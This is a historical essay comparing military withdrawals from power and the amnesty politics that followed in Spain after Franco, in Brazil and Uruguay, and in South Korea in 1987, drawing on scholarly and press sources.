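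Defenders of trials reply that the same fear may restrain rulers while they are in power. Kim and Sikkink (2010), in *Explaining the Deterrence Effect of Human Rights Prosecutions for Transitional Countries*, found less repression in countries that held prosecutions, and also in countries whose neighbours held them. Prosecutions abroad might have both effects, making an officer less willing to order torture but, if he has already ordered it, less willing to give up power.

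The reopening of the Argentine cases also makes it harder to offer a convincing amnesty today. The Due Obedience law protected its beneficiaries for 18 years. That might be long enough for a general of 65, but most of the men who mutinied to get the law were in their thirties and forties, young enough to be prosecuted after the protection ended.

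## Spain, 1975 to 1989: bringing Franco's army under elected government

When General Francisco Franco died in November 1975, Spain had no junta to remove. He had come to power by winning the civil war of 1936 to 1939, but by the 1970s civilians ran most of his government. Arab Reform Initiative's *The democratic consolidation of the military administration* calls the regime the dictatorship of a military officer rather than a military dictatorship, because Franco relied on the Church and a single party as well as the armed forces. Spain's civilians had to win obedience from officers who saw many of the new politicians as the side they had beaten in the war. Those officers were mostly in barracks already, whereas Argentina's civilians had to get officers out of the ministries.

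*Revolutionary versus reactionary* contrasts Portugal's army with Spain's, which stayed loyal to the old regime. Spain's army also had a good deal to lose. Narcís Serra, the Socialist defence minister from 1982 to 1991, described its position under Franco in *La política española de defensa* (1986). Each service had its own minister in the cabinet, military courts tried political offences, and the armed forces ran their own affairs. Units were stationed around the big cities to control the population, at the expense of preparing for a foreign attack.

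### Reform through Franco's own laws

Franco had chosen Prince Juan Carlos to succeed him as head of state. In July 1976 the new king appointed Adolfo Suárez, who had run Franco's single party, as prime minister. Suárez drafted a Law for Political Reform that provided for a freely elected parliament and submitted it to the existing parliament, which Franco had designed. In November its members voted 425 to 59 for the law, which abolished their own parliament, and in December 94% of voters approved it in a referendum. Because Suárez had followed Franco's laws, officers who had sworn to uphold those laws had no legal ground for resisting.

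*The Implications of Prior Regime Type for Transition Paths and Consolidation Tasks* treats Spain as the classic pacted transition, in which moderates in the regime and the opposition bargain with each other while each side restrains its own hardliners. This requires regime moderates who are free enough to negotiate and opposition leaders whose followers will accept the result. Suárez and the opposition leaders met these conditions. Reform started within Franco's system, and the two sides eventually agreed to dismantle that system.

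The army took no part in these talks, although Suárez tried to keep the generals informed. He explained his plans to senior commanders in September 1976, and some left believing he had promised never to legalise the Communist Party. He legalised it on 9 April 1977, during the Easter holiday. The navy minister, Admiral Gabriel Pita da Veiga, resigned, and Suárez had to bring an admiral out of retirement to replace him. The army's senior generals announced that the decision had caused revulsion in the ranks but that they would accept it out of discipline. The Communists won about 9% of the vote in the June election.

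That summer the government merged the three service ministries into a single Ministry of Defence under General Manuel Gutiérrez Mellado, a reformer and already deputy prime minister. He barred serving officers from party politics and promoted men he trusted over more senior hardliners, some of whom came to hate him. His reforms still left the army very independent. As Serra explains, the government created a board of joint chiefs of staff in 1977 to head the military chain of command and deliberately kept it separate from the ministry. A 1980 defence law made the prime minister responsible for directing a war but gave him no clear powers over the armed forces.

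### The Amnesty Law and Article 8

The new parliament passed the Amnesty Law in October 1977. The left had campaigned for it to free the remaining political prisoners. It covered politically motivated crimes, including killings, committed up to December 1976, and some committed later. It also covered offences that officials and police had committed while pursuing dissidents, which later prevented victims from prosecuting their torturers. Argentina's military granted itself amnesty, but in Spain an elected parliament passed the law by a huge majority, with Socialist and Communist votes.

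In 1974 some captains and majors, partly inspired by events in Portugal, founded the clandestine Democratic Military Union, which campaigned for elections. A court-martial convicted nine members in 1976 and expelled most of them. The Amnesty Law restored their pension rights but not their posts, because the high command refused to have them back, and Parliament let them return only at the end of 1986. Police torturers could keep their jobs under the same law. The generals cared more about who served beside them than about protection from prosecution, which few of them expected to need.

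The constitution of 1978 gave the army no council, veto or seats in parliament, but Article 8 gives the armed forces the mission of guaranteeing Spain's sovereignty and independence and defending its territorial integrity and constitutional order. The wording resembles that of a law Franco issued in 1967, which had "institutional order" in place of "constitutional order" and included the police among the guarantors. Some officers have read Article 8 as permission to act on their own judgement, but Article 97 puts the government in charge of military administration and national defence. In 2006 the government dismissed General José Mena after he suggested that the army might have to intervene if Catalonia's new statute went beyond the constitution.

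### The coup attempt of 23 February 1981

Antonio Tejero, a lieutenant colonel in the Civil Guard, Spain's militarised police, had plotted before. In November 1978 he and a few other officers met in a Madrid café called Galaxia and planned to seize the government while the king was abroad. Officers who had heard the plan reported it. A court-martial sentenced Tejero to seven months in prison and let him keep his rank.

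By early 1981, ETA, the Basque separatist group, was regularly killing officers, and many in the army believed that regional self-government was breaking up the country. Suárez had resigned. General Alfonso Armada, a former tutor and aide to the king, wanted to lead an emergency government that would include civilian politicians. Lieutenant General Jaime Milans del Bosch, who commanded the Valencia region, was prepared to back him with troops. Tejero wanted a military junta instead.

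On the evening of 23 February, deputies were voting to make Leopoldo Calvo Sotelo prime minister when Tejero burst in with 200 armed Civil Guards (The Olive Press, *Spain's Pedro Sanchez vows to release all top-secret files*, 2026). The guards fired into the ceiling. Gutiérrez Mellado, who was 68, walked up to them and ordered them to put down their weapons, and they tried to wrestle him to the floor but failed. In Valencia, Milans declared a state of emergency and sent about 1,800 men and dozens of tanks into the streets.

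The plotters also needed the Brunete armoured division, stationed near Madrid. They had told its officers that the king approved and that Armada would be at the palace with him. The division's commander telephoned the palace to check, and the king's secretary told him that Armada was not there and nobody was expecting him. The commander began recalling his units, and his superior in Madrid, General Guillermo Quintana Lacaci, made sure they obeyed. A detachment had already occupied the state television station, and one major later took about a hundred men to join Tejero. No other regional commander followed Milans, although several took hours to make their position clear.

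The king spent the evening telephoning the regional commanders. Around midnight Armada went into parliament to propose his government to the deputies, but Tejero learned that it would include Socialists and Communists and refused to let him speak to them. Shortly after one in the morning the king appeared on television in uniform and announced that he had ordered the commanders to uphold the constitutional order. Milans withdrew his tanks before dawn. Tejero surrendered at midday, after holding the deputies for about 18 hours.

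Tejero, Milans and Armada all claimed to be acting for the king, but, as Ara's *The documents from February 23rd support the official version of the coup* (2026) points out, nobody has ever proved it. They needed this claim because most officers would not have joined a rebellion against the king, their commander-in-chief, which is also why his order ended the coup. The outcome is less reassuring than it looks, because some of the officers who obeyed him that night might also have obeyed an order to join.

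A military court convicted thirty people in 1982, giving Tejero and Milans 30 years each and Armada six. The government appealed, and in April 1983 the civilian Supreme Court raised Armada's sentence to 30 years. The government decided to free him in December 1988, when he was one of two generals still in jail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Spain to Free Coup Officer*. Tejero was released in 1996.

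The sentences showed officers, as the Galaxia verdict had not, that rebellion could now end their careers and put them in prison, but the plotting continued. Navajas Zubeldia (2011), in *El fin del «problema militar»*, rejects the idea that the failed coup of 1981 worked as a vaccine against further attempts, because officers planned another for 27 October 1982, the day before an election that the Socialists won. Their plan included seizing the royal palace. Some of the 1981 plotters also regretted having left the king free, according to declassified papers quoted in Spain in English's *Declassified documents in Spain lift shadow over former king Juan Carlos* (2026). Investigators arrested the 1982 plotters weeks before the planned date.

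### How Serra's reforms worked

Serra took over the Ministry of Defence in December 1982. Many officers expected the Socialists to destroy the army, although a former defence minister estimated that 24% of it had voted for them. Navajas Zubeldia's *«No más golpes de Estado»* describes how carefully Serra avoided any comparison with Manuel Azaña, the war minister whose cuts in 1931 had turned many officers against the Republic. Serra's ministry talked of "modernisation" rather than reform. He wanted professional help without political ties, so he kept several officers from his predecessor's staff and stayed away from the Democratic Military Union.

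His central reform was a January 1984 law that rewrote the 1980 one. The prime minister could now order, coordinate and direct the armed forces, and the defence minister exercised much of that authority on his behalf. The joint chiefs became advisers, and a new chief of the defence staff worked directly under the minister. This replaced separate chains of command under the generals and the minister with a single one.

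Within days the government replaced the entire high command, and it did so again in 1986 and 1989. Serra thought it helped that officers saw three sets of commanders come and go under the same minister. Another law in 1985 limited the councils of senior generals to an advisory role. The government also took more control over promotions, which gave officers who wanted to rise more reason to please the ministry instead of one another.

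The army had far too many officers, and Serra needed them to leave without resisting. In June 1984 he raised pay, by 15.5% for sergeants and 33.2% for lieutenant generals, to bring it closer to civil servants' pay. He told the cabinet that a government about to shrink the forces sharply ought to pay the remaining men properly. Laws passed over the next two years cut the number of officers and career NCOs from 66,505 to 58,223, with the deepest cuts in the army. Those who left could join a voluntary "transitional reserve", where they kept an active officer's pay and might be promoted. By August 1985, 1,200 men had applied, according to press reports that Navajas Zubeldia cites.

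Serra also planned to reduce the army from 275,000 men to 195,000, and parliament cut compulsory service to a year. He disbanded the units that existed mainly to control territory and moved the rest to large bases outside the cities, where they had room for exercises. He presented this as improving readiness for war, but it also made it harder for a regional commander to do what Milans had done in Valencia.

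Under the 1945 code of military justice, the commander of a military region had the final say on its courts' verdicts. Two laws passed in 1985 limited military justice to military offences and let soldiers appeal to the courts against disciplinary punishments. They also moved crimes such as peacetime rebellion to the ordinary criminal code, so anyone who attempted another coup would face civilian judges from the start.

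ETA's campaign put all of this at risk. Just before the Socialists took office, its gunmen killed a general who had opposed the 1981 coup, and Serra later said that only ETA's attacks kept him awake at night. Some officers wanted the army to join the fight. The government refused because it thought this would support ETA's claim to be at war with the Spanish state. Navajas Zubeldia adds that using the army would have drawn officers back into politics.

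*Process from Authoritarianism to Democracy in Spain* (2003) uses Stepan's definition of civilian control, under which officers rarely contest an elected government's policies and accept having few reserved domains. The 1984 law dealt with the reserved domains. Resistance took longer to fade, and one of Serra's officials remembered it as fierce until 1985 or 1986. In June 1985 the intelligence service foiled a plan to murder the country's leaders at a military parade, and the government chose not to prosecute. Navajas Zubeldia dates the end of the military transition to 1989, when parliament passed a law on military careers and finished reforming the courts.

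### Did it matter that civilians were in charge?

The political scientist Felipe Agüero argues that Spain succeeded because civilians, rather than officers, ran the transition. Officers who are governing when a transition begins can set the timetable and demand concessions in return for leaving. Spain's officers were not governing, so they could only react to decisions civilians had already made. Pita da Veiga's resignation fits this argument well, since it did not reverse the legalisation of the Communist Party. The constitution also fits, since it did not give the army the kind of guarantees Portugal's officers had obtained two years earlier.

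Civilian leadership of the transition seems to explain why Spain's army got so few formal privileges better than it explains how quickly the army submitted. Officers ran much of Portugal's transition, yet parliament there abolished their council in 1982, two years before the date Agüero himself gives for effective civilian supremacy in Spain.

Agüero's argument also depends on counting the king as a civilian, at least in effect. Juan Carlos had trained as an officer, Franco had chosen him, and officers obeyed him as their commander. The minister who began the reforms was a serving general. *The Implications of Prior Regime Type for Transition Paths and Consolidation Tasks* also suggests that by the early 1970s Spain had nearly everything a stable democracy needs except free political institutions. It is hard to tell from one country how much each of these advantages mattered. Civilians were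 in charge largely because Franco had kept officers out of most of the government, and a country already under a junta cannot arrange that.

### The amnesty and the archives since

Spain's Amnesty Law has lasted far longer than Argentina's. In 2008 the judge Baltasar Garzón opened an investigation into disappearances under Franco. In 2012 the Supreme Court acquitted him of abusing his office but held that he had been wrong to investigate. Victims had also gone to a court in Buenos Aires, which opened a case in 2010. UN human rights bodies have urged Spain to repeal the law. Its defenders reply that the left demanded it and a freely elected parliament passed it, unlike a dictator's pardon for himself. Critics answer that deputies passed it in 1977 while Franco's army was still a threat, and that they could not forgive torture on behalf of the people who had suffered it.

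The Democratic Memory Law of 2022 requires courts to interpret the amnesty in line with international law, which does not allow governments to grant amnesty for crimes against humanity. The 2022 law did not repeal the amnesty, and Spanish courts have mostly continued to close cases alleging such crimes.

On 25 February 2026, the day Tejero died aged 93, the government published 153 classified documents on the 1981 coup attempt from the defence, interior and foreign ministries. They include orders to shoot to kill and describe the king's part in stopping the coup, according to *Spain releases secret 1981 coup documents after 45 years* (Artiles Garcia and Iniguez De Onzono, 2026). *Declassified documents reveal that 6 intelligence agents were involved in 1981 coup* (Catalan News, 2026) reports that six agents of the military intelligence service took part.

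The papers support the official account of the king's role, but Ara's *What do the 23-F papers leave unresolved?* (2026) lists Armada's planned government among the unresolved questions. Telecinco's *Los secretos del 23F al descubierto* (2026) notes that the release did not include the trial record, which remains with the Supreme Court. According to Cuatro's *Las incógnitas del 23F* (2026), Spain has declassified secret papers only eleven times in 58 years. In July 2025 the government approved a bill to replace the 1968 secrecy law and open most files automatically after 4 to 45 years, but in November Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez admitted he was struggling to find a majority for it.

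## Brazil and Uruguay since 1974: slow openings and amnesties

Unlike Spain's transition, which civilians ran, Brazil's was planned by a general and took eleven years. Rouquie (1982), in *Demilitarization and the Institutionalization of Military-Dominated Polities in Latin America*, notes that after seizing power in 1964 the armed forces always retained parties, elections and a legislature, under careful supervision. In his view, Latin American officers had no doctrine that could replace democracy as a source of legitimacy, so they claimed to be protecting or improving it. Rulers who make that claim eventually have to set a date for returning power to civilians.

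### Geisel against the security services

General Ernesto Geisel became president in March 1974 and promised a relaxation that would be "slow, gradual and secure". By then the army had almost wiped out the armed left, and the economy had been growing at about 10% a year. Mainwaring (1989), in *Transitions to Democracy and Democratic Consolidation*, calls this a paradox of success, in which rulers who have done well may decide that they can open up without losing much and reduce tensions inside the army. He adds that few of the men who begin such openings are democrats, and that they usually expect to stay in power.

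Geisel wanted to control the army's executions more than he wanted to end them. According to a CIA memorandum of April 1974, he agreed that the army could go on executing "dangerous subversives" as long as General João Figueiredo, the head of the national intelligence service, approved each case.

Geisel had reason to want control, because regional generals did not always command what happened in their own barracks. In the army's interrogation centres, known as DOI-CODI, captains and majors arrested and tortured suspects under the protection of the intelligence branch. As the guerrillas disappeared, the centres turned to Communists, journalists and trade unionists. In October 1975 the journalist Vladimir Herzog died under torture in the São Paulo centre, and the army claimed that he had hanged himself. When a metalworker, Manoel Fiel Filho, died there three months later, Geisel dismissed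 the regional commander without consulting the army minister, Sylvio Frota.

Frota became the hardliners' candidate for the presidency. On 12 October 1977, a public holiday, Geisel called him to the palace and dismissed him. Frota summoned the senior generals to Brasília, but Geisel's aides met them at the airport and drove them to the president instead. No unit rebelled, and Geisel was free to choose Figueiredo as his successor.

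He was just as firm with the opposition. The one legal opposition party had won 16 of the 22 Senate seats at stake in 1974. In April 1977 Geisel closed Congress for two weeks and changed the rules so that friendly state assemblies and councillors would pick a third of the senators. He did this under Institutional Act 5, a 1968 decree that let the president close Congress, remove elected politicians and suspend habeas corpus in political cases. He then gave up these powers through a constitutional amendment that ended the Act on the last day of 1978, so neither Figueiredo nor any hardliner who replaced him would have them.

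### From the amnesty to the electoral college

In August 1979 Brazil's Congress, where the government had a majority, passed an amnesty for political crimes and crimes "connected" with them. Families of prisoners and exiles had campaigned for an amnesty, and thousands of people came home or left prison because of it. The law did not mention torture, but the government took "connected" crimes to include whatever its own agents had done. Officers relied on that reading for protection, which they had secured almost six years before they left office, while they could still enforce it.

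Some officers in Brazil's security services kept resisting the political opening. In April 1981 a bomb exploded in a car outside a May Day concert in Rio de Janeiro, killing an army sergeant and wounding a captain. Both belonged to DOI-CODI, an army intelligence unit, and had evidently brought the bomb there. The army's inquiry blamed the left. President Figueiredo did not overturn that finding, but he kept to the timetable for the opening. In 1982 voters directly elected state governors for the first time since the 1960s, and the opposition won the largest states.

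In early 1984 millions of Brazilians joined rallies for a direct presidential election. The constitutional amendment to allow one needed 320 votes in the lower house, but on 25 April it got 298, with 65 against and more than 100 deputies absent. An electoral college would still choose the president, and the regime had designed it so that its candidate would win. But part of the government's party defected when it nominated Paulo Maluf, an unpopular former governor. The opposition's candidate, Tancredo Neves, had reassured the generals that he would not seek revenge. He took as his running mate José Sarney, who had led the government's party until a few months before, and won by 480 votes to 180 on 15 January 1985. Neves fell ill on the eve of his inauguration and died in April, so Brazil's first civilian president in 21 years was Sarney, who had supported the regime for most of that time.

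### What the army kept

In a 1988 book on the Brazilian army, Stepan listed eleven prerogatives that armed forces may keep under elected governments, including a constitutional role in politics, cabinet seats, and control of intelligence, police, promotions, state companies and military courts. He also assessed how openly the army contested the government's decisions. Brazil's army scored high on prerogatives and low on open conflict, a combination he called "unequal civilian accommodation". He considered the low conflict a bad sign because civilians were avoiding the subjects on which the army would have resisted.

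| Prerogative | Under Sarney, 1985 to 1990 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet seats | Six officers on active duty | None by right since 1999 |
| Running defence | Separate army, navy and air force ministries | One Defence Ministry since 1999 |
| Intelligence | A national service under a general | President Collor abolished it in 1990; a new agency followed in 1999 |
| State police | Militarised forces that serve as the army's reserve | Unchanged |
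| Military courts | Jurisdiction over soldiers and some civilians | Congress widened it in 2017 |

Article 142 of Brazil's 1988 constitution puts the armed forces under the president and makes them responsible for defending the country, guaranteeing the constitutional powers and, if one of those powers asks, guaranteeing law and order. The army minister had lobbied hard to keep the law-and-order clause. As with Article 8 in Spain, some people have read the article as giving the army a right to arbitrate between the president, Congress and the courts. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reading in April 2024.

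Mainwaring, writing in 1989, shared some of Stepan's pessimism. He thought military intrusion made it debatable whether Brazil was a democracy, and the country had not held a direct presidential election since 1960.

### Stepan or Hunter?

Wendy Hunter, another political scientist, disagreed with Stepan in the 1990s, arguing that the privileges an army keeps after leaving office matter less than what politicians want afterwards. Politicians win votes with roads, jobs and local projects, so they compete with the army for money and influence. Each time the army loses a confrontation and does nothing, they also fear it less.

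After military rule ended in Brazil, elected politicians sometimes overrode the armed forces. The constituent assembly gave workers a broad right to strike over the military ministers' objections. Fernando Collor, who won the direct presidential election of 1989, closed a secret nuclear test site and created a large reserve for the Yanomami people on the northern border despite the army's opposition. When Congress impeached him in 1992, the army did not intervene.

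Defence spending is weak evidence for either side of the argument. It was around 1% of national income by the early 1980s, when the generals still governed, and after rising in between it is about 1% again today. Civilians can hardly take credit for a low budget that they inherited. Most of the money goes on pay and pensions, which politicians have been reluctant to touch. When Congress cut civilian pensions in 2019, it gave soldiers easier terms and a new pay structure.

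The Defence Ministry is a better test, and at first it supported Hunter's argument. President Fernando Henrique Cardoso created it in June 1999 with a civilian minister, and the service chiefs lost their cabinet seats without resisting. But Cardoso had needed more than four years in office to do this, and the ministry never acquired many civilian specialists. In 2018 President Michel Temer put a general in charge. Jair Bolsonaro, a former army captain who became president in 2019, appointed three more generals as minister and gave thousands of soldiers civilian posts.

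This is a problem for Hunter's argument, though the argument can also explain it. If electoral competition reduces an army's privileges because politicians gain from cutting them, it can also restore them when a politician gains from siding with the army. Bolsonaro won office while praising the dictatorship. Stepan was right that a politician like Bolsonaro could use the privileges nobody had removed, but wrong if he meant that the army would use them on its own account.

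### The amnesty in the courts

Brazil's bar association asked the Supreme Court to rule that the 1979 amnesty law did not cover torturers. In 2010 the court refused, by seven votes to two. The majority held that the amnesty was broad, general and two-sided, according to Exame's *Dino vota por afastar Lei de Anistia* (2026). O Povo's *Lei da Anistia* (2026) quotes the court's president, Cezar Peluso, who said that Brazil had chosen "the path of concord". A column in Brasil 247, *STF pode enterrar a anistia a crimes da ditadura*, objects that the victims were never asked to agree. The majority's best evidence for a settlement came from 1985, when a civilian was already president and Congress repeated the amnesty in the amendment that called the constituent assembly.

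Later in 2010 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled against Brazil in Gomes Lund, a case about guerrillas and peasants whom the army had killed or made to disappear in the Araguaia region of the Amazon in the early 1970s. It found that amnesties blocking the investigation and punishment of such crimes are incompatible with the American Convention on Human Rights, which Brazil has ratified. Brazilian courts mostly kept following their own Supreme Court. A national truth commission worked from 2012 to 2014, counted 434 dead and disappeared, and named 377 people as responsible, none of whom went to prison as a result.

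Prosecutors have since looked for crimes that the amnesty law does not cover. Hiding a body is a continuing offence under Brazilian law, lasting until the body is found, so they argue that it falls outside an amnesty limited to acts between 2 September 1961 and 15 August 1979. In February 2026 Justice Flávio Dino voted to accept this argument in a case against two officers from Araguaia. He wrote that rejecting it would turn the amnesty into a safe-conduct for future offences. Justice Alexandre de Moraes then interrupted the vote to study the case. O Liberal's *Ações sobre desaparecidos no regime militar vão ser julgadas em sessão presencial* reports that in March he asked for the full court to hear it in person with three others, including that of Rubens Paiva, a former congressman who disappeared in 1971. The ruling will bind every lower court. If Dino's view wins, the amnesty will still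 protect an officer who killed a prisoner and left the body where the family could find it, but an officer who hid the body could be prosecuted for hiding it.

### The trial of Bolsonaro and his generals

Bolsonaro lost the 2022 election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, Bolsonaro's supporters ransacked Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. Prosecutors charged Bolsonaro with having plotted a coup before the attack, and said the plot included plans to kill Lula. The commanders of the army and the air force testified that he had shown them plans for emergency measures to overturn the result, and that they had refused to support them. The air force chief said the navy's commander had offered his troops.

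In September 2025 a Supreme Court panel sentenced Bolsonaro to 27 years and three months. It also convicted his former navy commander, Admiral Almir Garnier, and three retired army generals, Walter Braga Netto, Augusto Heleno and Paulo Sérgio Nogueira. Braga Netto and Nogueira had been his defence ministers. Brazil had never before punished officers of that rank for attempting a coup.

Bolsonaro's allies wanted a broad amnesty. Congress instead passed a bill in December 2025 that leaves the convictions in place and shortens the sentences. Courts may no longer add together the penalties for a coup and for abolishing democratic rule when both belong to the same plot, and prisoners can move to less restrictive custody sooner. People who acted as part of a crowd get a further reduction of one third to two thirds unless they led or financed the crowd (The Rio Times, *Brazil Court Tests Law Cutting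 Coup Terms*, 2026). Lula vetoed the bill on the anniversary of the riots. Congress overrode him on 30 April 2026, by 318 votes to 144 in the lower house and 49 to 24 in the Senate. The day after the law took effect, Moraes suspended it for those convicted over the riots and the plot. Exame's *Moraes e Toffoli votam favoravelmente à Lei da Dosimetria* (2026) gives the full sequence.

The court began voting on the law on 4 December 2026, with a deadline of 15 December. Moraes now voted to uphold it, and four colleagues soon joined him, leaving the court one vote short of a majority, according to TNOnline's *STF tem cinco votos para validar Lei da Dosimetria*. Bolsonaro's term could fall to about 20 years, though Moraes would have to recalculate sentences case by case. Veja's *Voto de Moraes abre caminho para reduzir pena de Bolsonaro* links his change of mind partly to the October elections,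 which produced a Senate majority open to impeaching justices. Lula was re-elected in the same elections, beating Bolsonaro's son Flávio, who had promised to pardon his father.

In his vote, quoted in Folha de Pernambuco's *Lei da Dosimetria*, Moraes also wrote that any law or decree granting even a partial pardon to those convicted over the coup attempt would be unconstitutional. If a majority adopts that reasoning, officers planning another coup could no longer count on Congress to forgive them.

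### Uruguay: a plebiscite the generals lost

Uruguay's army took over gradually in 1973, with the elected president, Juan María Bordaberry, as its partner. Bordaberry was more authoritarian than the generals. In 1976 he proposed abolishing the parties and basing the state on the armed forces alone, and the high command removed him for it. Rouquie describes a garrison state that still had a civilian president and almost no officers in the cabinet, and that suspended the parties without dissolving them.

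The generals then wrote a constitution that gave the armed forces a formal share in executive power and allowed the two traditional parties to return. On 30 November 1980 about 57% of voters rejected it. The generals had controlled the campaign and could have falsified the count, but they published and accepted the result. They lost the chance to leave behind their own constitution, unlike Chile's army, which had won a plebiscite on its constitution that September.

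Talks with the parties collapsed in 1983 over the Uruguayan army's demands for a permanent say in security. A year later the generals asked for less, and on 3 August 1984, at the Naval Club in Montevideo, they agreed with the Colorado Party, the left-wing Broad Front and a small Catholic party to hold elections in November. The army kept a National Security Council, but only to advise the president, who would choose the service commanders from names the generals put forward. These terms would lapse after a year unless the new parliament made them permanent, which it did not. The generals also insisted on barring two leaders from standing: Líber Seregni of the Broad Front, and Wilson Ferreira of the National Party, who was in a military prison. The National Party refused to sign. Julio María Sanguinetti of the Colorados won the presidency.

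### The law that voters kept

The signatories always denied having discussed prosecutions at the Naval Club. In 1985 parliament gave political prisoners an amnesty that left out soldiers and police, and victims began going to court. The army commander, General Hugo Medina, who had negotiated the pact, made it known that he was keeping his officers' summonses in his safe. On 22 December 1986, just before the first officers were due to testify, parliament passed a law declaring that the state's power to punish political crimes committed by soldiers and police before March 1985 had "expired". Its first article attributes this to "the logic of the events" that followed the 1984 agreement. The law passed with votes from the National Party, which had rejected the pact, and against the votes of the Broad Front, which had signed it.

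Brazil's officers got their amnesty before leaving power, from a legislature they controlled, while Uruguay's officers got theirs from a free parliament 21 months after leaving, by refusing to appear in court. The weapons Uruguay's army still had therefore seem to have mattered more than the bargaining at the Naval Club, much as in Argentina after the Easter mutiny.

Opponents of Uruguay's amnesty law collected signatures from a quarter of the electorate to force a referendum. On 16 April 1989 voters kept the law by a margin of about 15 points, although Montevideo voted to repeal it. Some voters feared a confrontation with the army, and others accepted Sanguinetti's argument that it was unfair to forgive the guerrillas but try the soldiers.

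Fear explains the second vote, on 25 October 2009, much less well. By then the Broad Front had governed for four years and some of the dictatorship's leaders were in prison. About 48% voted to annul the law, short of the majority required. The rules worked against annulment, because supporters had to add a separate slip to their ballot and everyone who left it out counted as opposed. Six days before the vote, the Supreme Court had found the law unconstitutional in the case of a student who died in custody.

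By then the law's protection had already weakened. The law let the government decide which cases it covered, and President Tabaré Vázquez, who took office in 2005, began to exclude cases. A judge jailed Bordaberry in 2006. In 2009 another sentenced General Gregorio Álvarez, the last military president, to 25 years, and he died a prisoner in 2016. In 2011 the Inter-American Court ruled in the Gelman case that two popular votes could not make the law valid, because a majority has no right to waive the punishment of grave abuses. Parliament restored the power to prosecute that October.

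## South Korea since 1987: free elections, the Hanahoe purge and the trials

South Korea's ruling officers allowed a free presidential election in 1987, and their candidate, a retired general, won it, whereas Uruguay's generals had lost the vote they organised in 1980. But the South Korean officers left office without an amnesty, and in 1995 a president from their own party had two of them arrested.

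### A secret society in the army

Hanahoe, roughly "Group of One", was a private network of army officers. Park Chung-hee, the general who had seized power in 1961, sponsored it to keep personal control of the army. Its leaders, Chun Doo-hwan and Roh Tae-woo, had been classmates at the Korea Military Academy, and most members came from Park's home region in the south-east. According to *Institutionalising Civilian Control of the Military in New Democracies* (Kuehn 2016), members got the best posts, especially in military intelligence and the elite units around Seoul, and the president got commanders who owed him their careers. *Intra-Military Divisions and Democratization in South Korea* (Kim 2013) shows from the records of 2,666 academy graduates that promotions favoured this small group.

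Park's intelligence chief shot him dead in October 1979. As head of the Defense Security Command, the military's intelligence service, Chun ran the investigation. On 12 December his men seized the army chief of staff, whom he accused of involvement, and Roh brought troops to Seoul from his division near the border. The coup succeeded because Hanahoe cut across the chain of command. The general commanding the capital garrison tried to resist, but several of his own officers were members and sided with Chun.

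In May 1980 Chun had martial law extended to the whole country and the opposition leader Kim Dae-jung arrested. People in the south-western city of Gwangju protested, and special forces under Hanahoe officers attacked them. Residents seized weapons and drove the soldiers out, and Chun sent regular troops to retake the city. The official count was about 200 civilian deaths, but dissidents and human rights groups estimated well over 1,000.

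Chun became president that summer. According to the CIA's *The South Korean Military* (1987), the army supported him after he promised to serve only one term, which suggests other officers could still set limits on him. He later weakened those limits by playing academy classes off against one another and extending the careers of loyal generals.

Gwangju made leaving power more dangerous for these men. Some officers told the Americans that an opposition government would hold the army responsible for the killings and use them to justify purging the officer corps. But Gwangju also made it harder to stay in power by force, because senior officers blamed it for the public's hostility and did not want to repeat it.

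### June 1987

Chun's term was due to end in February 1988. In April 1987 he broke off talks on constitutional reform and announced that an electoral college would choose his successor, as it had chosen him. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Plan to Coax S. Korea to Democracy Shattered* (1987) noted that the government could easily manipulate this process. On 10 June, the day the ruling party nominated Roh, protests broke out across the country. They lasted more than two weeks, and office workers joined the students.

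Chun considered using the army. On 24 June he met Kim Young-sam, the other main opposition leader, who warned him that martial law would mean "your end", as the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported. Chun replied that he would do whatever was necessary to restore order.

Chun's senior officers argued against martial law. According to the CIA, they doubted they could sustain it against such strong popular opposition. Many also thought it would cost Seoul the 1988 Olympics, and some undecided officers came out against it after American warnings, including a letter from President Reagan to Chun. The CIA cautioned that its reporting on military opinion was impressionistic.

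On 29 June Roh announced that he accepted the opposition's main demand, a direct presidential election, along with seven other measures. The CIA recorded what had happened to each by November and what officers thought of it.

| Roh's promise | Progress by November 1987 | Officers' view |
|---|---|---|
| Direct presidential election | Voters approved a new constitution in October | Most preferred the old system, but many accepted the change to calm the unrest |
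| A fair election law | Passed | Many expected the ruling party to tilt it |
| Political rights for Kim Dae-jung, release of detainees | Rights restored, about 2,000 people freed | Strongly opposed |
| Stronger basic rights | New constitution included habeas corpus and the right to strike | Feared more student and labour unrest |
| End of the press censorship law | Still on the books, but not enforced | Added to their worries |
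| Elected local councils | Under discussion | Unknown |
| Dialogue between the parties | Opposition taking part | Probably acceptable |
| Action against common crime | Unknown | Unlikely to object |

The list contains no protection for soldiers. The new constitution gave the army no council or veto either, and it added a clause requiring the armed forces to stay politically neutral.

Scholars disagree about why Chun held back. *Intra-Military Divisions and Democratization in South Korea* argues that officers whom Hanahoe had shut out of promotion became resistant, which weakened the government's ability to suppress the protests. *Another View on the Relationship Between Democratization and Intra-Military Division* replies that economic development clearly contributed, by raising education levels and moving people into cities and industry. The dissertation *Democratization in South Korea during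 1979-1987* holds that the opposition won without any significant split in the regime.

The CIA's evidence only partly supports the promotion argument. Younger officers did resent Chun's favouritism, but some of the men who helped the transition were at the centre of the regime. Chung Ho-yong, who had commanded the special forces in 1980, became defence minister in July 1987 and cited American opposition to martial law when he gathered military support for Roh's plan.

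### The vote

The two opposition leaders, Kim Young-sam and Kim Dae-jung, could not agree on a single candidate, and both ran. On 16 December Roh won with 36.6% of the vote, ahead of Kim Young-sam with 28.0%, Kim Dae-jung with 27.0% and Kim Jong-pil, who had been Park's prime minister, with 8.1%. The two opposition leaders had 55% between them, so either would probably have beaten Roh if the other had not run, although some of Kim Young-sam's more conservative voters might have preferred a general to Kim Dae-jung.

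Roh's offer to restore Kim Dae-jung's political rights made this split possible. Roh may have intended the split, but most officers evidently did not see the advantage, since they disliked this promise most.

### Why the officers asked for so little

An amnesty is most useful to rulers who expect to lose. An officer who expects his side to win the election probably won't need one, but he has to make concessions to get it either way. Asking for an amnesty would also have reminded voters of Gwangju a few months before the election. Winning the presidency gave the officers more than an amnesty could, because the president influenced prosecutors and chose the generals. Most military regimes have no candidate who could win, which may be why the armies in Brazil and Uruguay put more effort into legal protection.

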